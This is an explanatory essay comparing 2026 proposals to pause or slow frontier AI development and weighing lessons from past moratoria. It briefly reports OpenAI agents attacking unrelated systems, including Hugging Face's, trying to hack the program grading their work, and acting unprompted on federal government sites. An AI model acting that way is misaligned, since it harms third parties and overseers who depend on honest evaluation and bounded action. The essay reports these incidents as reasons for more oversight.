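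The halt would last until AI development was no longer "catastrophically dangerous", which could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of proven success in alignment research (which tries to make AI systems act as people intend), agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are much more specific than those in the October statement, though the researchers leave the details open.

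They accept that the plan would delay useful technology, end the American lead, and create powers that governments might abuse. They also say the political will does not exist yet, and suggest building up to the plan in stages. But they oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

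### Pause first, then negotiate

The institute's researchers think an American pause would give the world only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, still wants the pause to come before any deal. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. American leaders would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, possibly along the lines of the institute's draft.

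If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race for superintelligence regardless, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China. The length of the initial pause would therefore depend on a rival's behaviour, as with the American restriction on anti-satellite tests in 1985. Somebody would still have to judge when talks had failed, and companies losing money during the pause would want that judgement made early.

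Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. A slowdown by the United States alone would therefore end too soon.

### Slowing down without a pause

In his first essay on pacing, published in September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view since 2023. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their work.

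Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own staff, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
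- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

He argued that if this delayed dangerous levels of capability by even a year or two, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk, because they can learn so much from current models.

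More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already made a similar request in July, according to the think tank IFP. They called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned Amodei's ideas into principles for American legislation. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

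His most specific proposal for slowing progress would require a company that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater abilities to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait considerably. He also wants a conditional limit, under which the government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas.

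Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. He has more doubts about deciding model by model whether safeguards are adequate, and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to measure, although it would restrict harmless research too.

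In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader. This objection applies more strongly to an agreement among companies than to the legislation Amodei proposed later.

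### Limits relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the day of Amodei's second essay. It proposes that frontier laboratories agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as people gained confidence in safety methods and as human abilities grew. But Altman and Brockman also think it is imperative to keep building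 smarter AI, so they are proposing a conditional limit, not a pause.

They point to perplexity as a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed as a shared measure a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten. Laboratories can calculate it easily, but they would have to use the same test text, and somebody would have to set the score below which a model is considered unsafe.

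The two principles contain no such number. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the laboratories later agree on thresholds, but until they do, the proposal does not require anyone to stop.

### A power to limit growth

Members of Congress have also drafted legislation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let a government regulator require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but would not itself order a slowdown. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others. According to the newsletter *Transformer*, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

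The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction of new AI data centres would work less directly, since companies could still train models in the ones they already have.

| Proposal | Type | Scope | Who would act | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories, or else governments | After at least six months |
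| Statement, October 2025 | Pause | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Pause | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The United States, China and as many others as possible | When development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after decades |
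| Plan described by Lifland | Pause, then a negotiated slowdown | AI research and development | The United States first, then China too | The pause ends with a deal, or when talks fail |
| Waiting period proposed by Amodei | Slowdown | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Companies, under American law | After 60 to 90 days for each model, unless an agency extends it |
| Limits proposed by OpenAI | Conditional limit | How far AI may exceed human ability | Frontier laboratories together | No end date, but the limits can loosen |
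| SAFE AI Act draft | Power to order a slowdown | Growth in AI capabilities | US government | Presumably when the government lifts the limits |

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI has paused training twice, first in July after the attack on Hugging Face became public. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had halted its frontier training and moved resources to safety. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, the agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

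These were short but real moratoria. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company alone would decide whether it had met that condition, and it expected to need further pauses as new problems appeared. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

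In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers could keep using its existing models.

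Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to use its chips for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Readers of the essay can't check whether the suggestion is true, but the outside evaluators now working with Anthropic might be able to.

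The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which gives a wide range of possible results. Lifland assumed that Anthropic would continue its research while pretraining was delayed, and he thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks, presumably because researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when training starts.

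The same group expects a larger effect from another measure Anthropic announced. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These waits add up because they apply to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

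These estimates measure only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than three days of slower progress. The delay could also do the company considerable commercial harm while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

### The antitrust suit

OpenAI and Anthropic took these measures separately. Slowing down together is legally riskier in the United States, where competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they sell. On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reported. Altman and Musk had welcomed Amodei's essay.

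The subscribers will need to show more than a shared opinion among rival executives, because antitrust law distinguishes an agreement from similar decisions that companies reach independently. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous about further meetings between rival companies. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

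OpenAI's November proposal is more exposed to this kind of claim than the essay was, because it explicitly asks competitors to agree on limits to their products. A law requiring the limits or a waiver covering them would largely remove the problem.

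## Which lessons carry over to an AI pause?

Supporters of an AI pause often argue from precedent. People have stopped risky activities before and sometimes used the time to make them safer, so they could do the same with AI. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Governments can define the activity they want to suspend.
2. The companies and countries bound by the pause will comply.
3. The activity will not move out of reach.
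4. Somebody will use the time to write rules and do the research the rules depend on.
5. The pause will end when it should.

These conditions don't have to hold perfectly, since a pause that a few small firms evade still holds back the rest. But they affect one another. If the definition covers less each year, the pause becomes easier to evade and cannot safely last as long.

### Defining what to stop

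The gain-of-function funding pause depended on officials predicting whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, which they struggled to do consistently. A new AI model's abilities are just as hard to predict, but a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, so a government can set a limit on operations and check in advance whether a run would exceed it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a limit also stops large models with dangers nobody has thought of, which tests for dangerous abilities would miss.

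A limit on computing power restricts less each year because better methods let researchers build equally capable models with less of it. For example, they might remove useless text from the training data, so the model learns more from each page, or design a model that uses only part of its network for each word.

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today, which is 100 times the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could reach the ability without exceeding the limit after a little over four years.

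*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls to roughly a third each year. But their range is five to 14 months. If the halving time is five months, the limit would hold for less than three years.

| Years after the limit is set | Computing needed, as a multiple of the limit, if it falls threefold a year | The same, if it halves every five months |
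|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 19 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, expects a pause to slow this progress because researchers need a lot of computing power to test new methods. But AI systems that do research could speed it up.

Governments could also keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly and use a broad set of tests to decide when to lower it. If a new model matched an older one with less computing, the panel would lower the limit. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's computing thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

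Lowering the limit would keep the definition current, but it would make the pause more intrusive every year. If the computing needed for the same abilities fell threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. The draft agreement currently requires no approval for a training run of that size, which the 16 chips it lets people keep unmonitored could complete in under a week. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope that a halt could exempt consumer computers, but say it could not if dangerous work came to need very little computing.

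A limit on training runs also does not cover other ways of making AI more capable. Developers can train a finished model further, or run many copies of it to do research. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat control over these activities as separate from control over the original training. Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining to slow progress little because research continues.

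### Getting companies and countries to comply

Most laboratories had to obey the gain-of-function pause because they needed the government's money. AI companies don't need that money, but they all need advanced chips, which very few firms can supply. Carlsmith names ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of those chips. A government that controlled the chip supply would have leverage over developers much like a funder's leverage over a laboratory.

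Barnett and colleagues describe a plan that relies almost entirely on this. It is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Production is concentrated in dozens of large, expensive factories, and a rival country could use satellite images and electricity records to check that they had shut down. Barnett and colleagues think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips, depending on how soon it began. That estimate now looks optimistic. In 2025 they expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years, and well over half of that time has passed. Better methods also make every existing chip more useful.

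Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but that chips that could report their own location or enforce limits on their use did not yet exist, even as working prototypes.

The commercial stakes are much higher than in most of the earlier cases. Amazon, for example, gave up little when it stopped selling facial recognition to police. An AI pause would stop companies from improving their main product after they had spent billions of dollars on the equipment to do it. Opponents of a pause like to cite the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head announced a plan in September 2025 to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

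Companies with so much to lose are unlikely to stop for long just because others ask them to, but a law could make them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement inside a single country, because governments already forbid some dangerous research and serious enforcement usually deters most people. He also thinks it reasonable to demand as much evidence of safety from AI companies as from airlines or nuclear plants. Stopping companies in rival countries is harder, because no government can pass laws for its rivals.

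### Would a rival country stop too?

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it could be closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter should help catch the stag if the others will, but should otherwise catch a hare alone.

In Carlsmith's example, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first in a race, and a 60 per cent chance if your rival does. If your rival is racing, you have a good reason to race. But suppose the risk would fall to 10 per cent if neither country rushed. If only your country raced, it would add 40 percentage points to the risk, which is probably too much to accept for more influence over the future. Each country does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government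 that insists its rival will never stop may help make that true. Carlsmith adds that none of this helps if a leader doesn't believe in the danger and would race anyway.

Roussel and colleagues have modelled this idea. Two countries each choose once, either to race for superintelligence or to pause and concentrate on safety. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first, but if a country that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. They assume no such risk if the winner paused, and they base the 15 per cent figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

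Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

Here r is the 15 per cent risk from racing, q is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

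For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race (q = 0.5 and W = 1), with σ set at 0.1, the lower of the two values the paper uses, the formula gives about 1.6. A joint pause is then stable if both governments think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Below that ratio, both countries race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, in which each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, a threshold given by a second formula, each should pause even if its rival races, so both pause.

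If one country is ahead and has a three-in-four chance of winning, it should join a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.3, but its rival should not join until C reaches about 2.9. The country that is behind is harder to persuade because it gains more from a rival's caution. So if the United States is in the lead, an American pause may not persuade China to join. Greater uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to reach, because neither side can then be confident of winning a race.

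The model refutes the claim that a pause can never be in a country's interest. But it assumes that pausing removes all the danger, which is one of the things anyone arguing from precedent has to show. It also leaves out secret cheating and domestic politics, and lets each country choose only once. In practice, a country's choice depends on how bad its leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief has been strengthening since 2023, and cite opinion polls, statements by experts, international summits and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the appeals the paper cites, though that doesn't affect the mathematics.

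### Keeping the work within reach

Singapore's pause on data centres pushed some companies to nearby Johor, where land and power were cheaper. A company trying to escape an AI pause could likewise rent computing power abroad and send a finished model there as a file. But it would still need chips, and a coalition that included the main chipmaking countries could restrict supplies to any country that refused to join. Singapore had no such control over the equipment that went into Johor's data centres. A government can also apply its laws to its own citizens abroad, as the United States did when a doctor took his gene experiments to Israel and Italy.

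Rivals that never stopped are a bigger problem than companies that move. If a Chinese company carried on with its own plans during an American pause, the pause would fail to prevent the danger, even though this would not count as displacement because the company would have done the same work anyway. Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese pause would last only a couple of years before the next country caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide.

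The consequences of AI development also spread further than those of a data centre. When Singapore's pause pushed a data centre to Johor, the demand for water moved there too. But if a company abroad lost control of a superintelligent system, the countries that had paused would also suffer. In this respect AI is more like the altered flu viruses, which could have crossed a border after an accident anywhere.

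Secret work would be hard to rule out. Using the estimate that computing needs halve every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. One with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half, provided it had access to the best methods. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity, but a small team developing better methods is harder to spot. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of the treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective inspections and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret programme for years.

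Searching for every such team would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. One of his main worries is that international restraint could concentrate power, either by merging countries' AI projects or by making one country strong enough to impose a pause on everyone else. He also thinks advocates have been too reluctant to admit that a pause could cost democracies their lead over authoritarian states. A less ambitious pause would avoid some of these dangers. He guesses that by controlling chips, a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, though probably not for decades.

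### Using the time

The biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had guidelines within two years, partly because laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. An AI pause would therefore have to leave time for safety research as well as for drafting rules.

Some of the work is ordinary government business, such as deciding which tests a model must pass, who runs them and what happens if it fails. Legislators and regulators could do much of this in a year or two if they made it a priority, although New York's environment department could not produce even a draft study of cryptocurrency mining in that time. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft, probably with help from intelligence agencies. The slowest part is likely to be alignment research, most of which requires close access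 to advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in *We're not ready* that better information security could take years, and that nobody could predict when the necessary alignment breakthroughs would come, so even decades might not be enough. If he is right, a six-month pause would help governments develop rules but would do little for alignment research.

Who pays for the research also matters. Deep-sea mining contractors cut their spending on exploration, which includes studies of marine life, as the rules that would let them mine were repeatedly delayed. AI companies employ many of the leading alignment researchers, and might cut spending on their work if a pause reduced the companies' income and they did not expect to sell a better model. A government that wanted results would probably have to fund some of the research itself and make companies give outside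 researchers access to their models.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Some people support an AI pause but want to wait. In *AI pause*, Katja Grace, a researcher who has written about slowing AI since at least 2022, lists several common reasons for delay, all of which she finds very questionable. One is that researchers should have the most advanced AI possible to study and to help them. Others are that current models are not yet dangerous, that the world can tolerate only a few months of pausing and should save them, and that the public might turn against safety work if it stopped AI and nothing bad happened.

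The case for waiting has some merit. People who tried to align the models of 2019 could have learned only so much about those of 2026. Carlsmith also points out that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so he places much of his hope in AI systems that can do the research safely. Geoengineering poses a similar difficulty, because an experiment large enough to settle the scientific questions might come close to what people wanted to stop.

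But a pause on stronger models need not take away existing ones, which can already do a good deal of research. The argument for waiting was much stronger in 2023, when models could contribute little to research. Waiting also has a drawback. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that a pause would be difficult now but harder once AI had reached human level. One likely reason is that companies and armed forces would by then rely on it.

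Helping safety researchers would still conflict with preventing secret progress. Using many AI systems for alignment research takes a great deal of computing power, which a dishonest laboratory could use to improve its models instead. Even honest alignment research can uncover methods that make AI more capable. Stricter controls would reduce both risks but would also slow the safety research that justified the pause.

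Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book on superintelligence inspired the draft agreement, instead want scientists to use the pause to find ways to make humans smarter first, because they think people today are not intelligent enough for the task. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the techniques, create the smarter people and then wait for them to solve the problem. That would require a much longer pause than he thinks governments could maintain.

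### Ending it at the right time

An AI pause could fail by ending too early or by lasting too long. California's limit on facial recognition expired before legislators could agree on a replacement, and the whaling moratorium continued after the scientific review that was supposed to inform the decision to end it.

Carlsmith expects long pauses to be hard to sustain because new leaders may withdraw from an agreement, more countries will become able to build advanced AI, and secret research will be difficult to stop. He thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but that no restraint will be tight enough to make that a real option. If he is right, supporters of a pause should worry much more about it ending too early than about it never ending.

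Critics who fear a permanent pause reply that it could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Investors would put their money elsewhere, engineers would change careers, and students would choose other subjects. After ten years, few people would have the skills to restart the work or a reason to demand it. American nuclear power is a worrying example. Hardly any company began building a reactor in the United States between the late 1970s and 2013, although no law forbade it. When construction resumed, the industry had lost much of its experience. One project ran about seven years late and cost more than twice its original budget, and the owners of another abandoned it half-built.

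A short AI pause would be easier to recover from than a halt in reactor construction. Companies could still sell their existing models, so they would keep many of their engineers and customers. The models, data and published methods would also survive, whereas a firm that stops building reactors loses suppliers and skilled welders. A long halt in chip production would be much closer to the nuclear case, because a factory that stands idle for years loses its trained staff and suppliers. So the risk of being unable to restart depends heavily on what governments stop and for how long.

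Carlsmith also suggests deciding when to end a pause by comparing the benefits and harms of one more year. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and protect people from other disasters, so even if a pause works perfectly, people will die whom earlier development could have saved. He puts an average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75 per cent, and the yearly risk that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation or its prospects at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a pause could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

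If a year of research would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, a year's delay would be easily worthwhile on Carlsmith's figures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive today and put their average yearly risk of death at 2.5 per cent. By that measure, the delay would do them slightly more harm than good. Bostrom concludes that people living now would benefit from a delay of a few years at most, or thereabouts. Carlsmith thinks the 2.5 per cent is too high and gives much more weight to future generations.

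On either view, the starting level of risk matters less than how fast it is falling. A pause should continue while research is making AI much safer each year, and end when another year would add little, even if some risk remains. Waiting for proof of safety, or for nearly all scientists to agree, could keep a pause going long after it had stopped doing much good, as happened when members of the whaling commission kept asking for further safeguards. But officials using Carlsmith's test would still have to rely on judgment, because nobody can measure the yearly fall in risk with anything close to the precision the test requires.

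Somebody also has to be able to give permission. This is fairly simple within one country, because a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. It would be much harder for an international body. An American company might have to reveal how it had trained a new model to show that the model was safe, and the US government would fear that inspectors working for China would pass the methods on. If China then used them in a secret project, the pause would also become harder to maintain. Carlsmith sees no easy solution. Countries might therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to agree on how to start again, which is roughly what happened when the parties to the biodiversity convention dealt with geoengineering.

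He thinks it is a mistake to imagine one long pause followed by a return to the old race. He prefers an arrangement in which developers would need permission at each new level of ability, and regulators could adjust their standards if unapproved projects were catching up. This would be closer to a governance framework than a moratorium, but governments might need a moratorium while they set it up.

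### Are the precedents too different?

One objection is that the earlier cases tell us little about AI, whatever they show about other moratoria. No previous moratorium stopped a technology that was useful in nearly every industry and to every army, could be copied as a file, and might help to improve itself. Most of the activities they stopped were small or unprofitable. The possible harm is also much greater with AI, since a failed pause might end in human extinction.

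These differences make it pointless to apply the earlier cases' success rate to AI, but many of the problems in those cases had little to do with the technology. Officials missed deadlines when they faced no consequences for being late, whether they were writing rules about viruses or studying cryptocurrency mines. Whoever benefited from inaction had an advantage in disputes over both whales and body cameras. The people running an AI pause would work in the same kinds of ministries and legislatures, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to behave differently.

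The reply is much weaker on rivalry, because no country in these cases gave up a large military or economic advantage while a rival remained free to take it. The closest evidence is discouraging. The countries that cared most about whaling found ways around the moratorium, and the countries with the most reason to keep anti-satellite missiles refused to join the American pledge. Compliance seems to have fallen as the sacrifice grew, and an AI pause would require a larger sacrifice than any of these moratoria did.

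Some of the differences make a pause easier, however. Very few companies can make advanced chips, whereas anyone with a ship could spread iron in the sea. A government that took the risk of losing control of AI seriously would also want to avoid causing that catastrophe, if only to protect itself, whereas Japan and Norway did not have to fear that their own whaling would destroy them.

The biggest difference between past moratoria and an AI pause may be the chance to correct mistakes. Officials had years to revise the first rules on gain-of-function research after those rules proved too narrow, and governments that disliked the 1988 Antarctic mining convention could replace it. If an AI pause ended too soon and the warnings about superintelligence were right, there might be no chance to fix the mistake.
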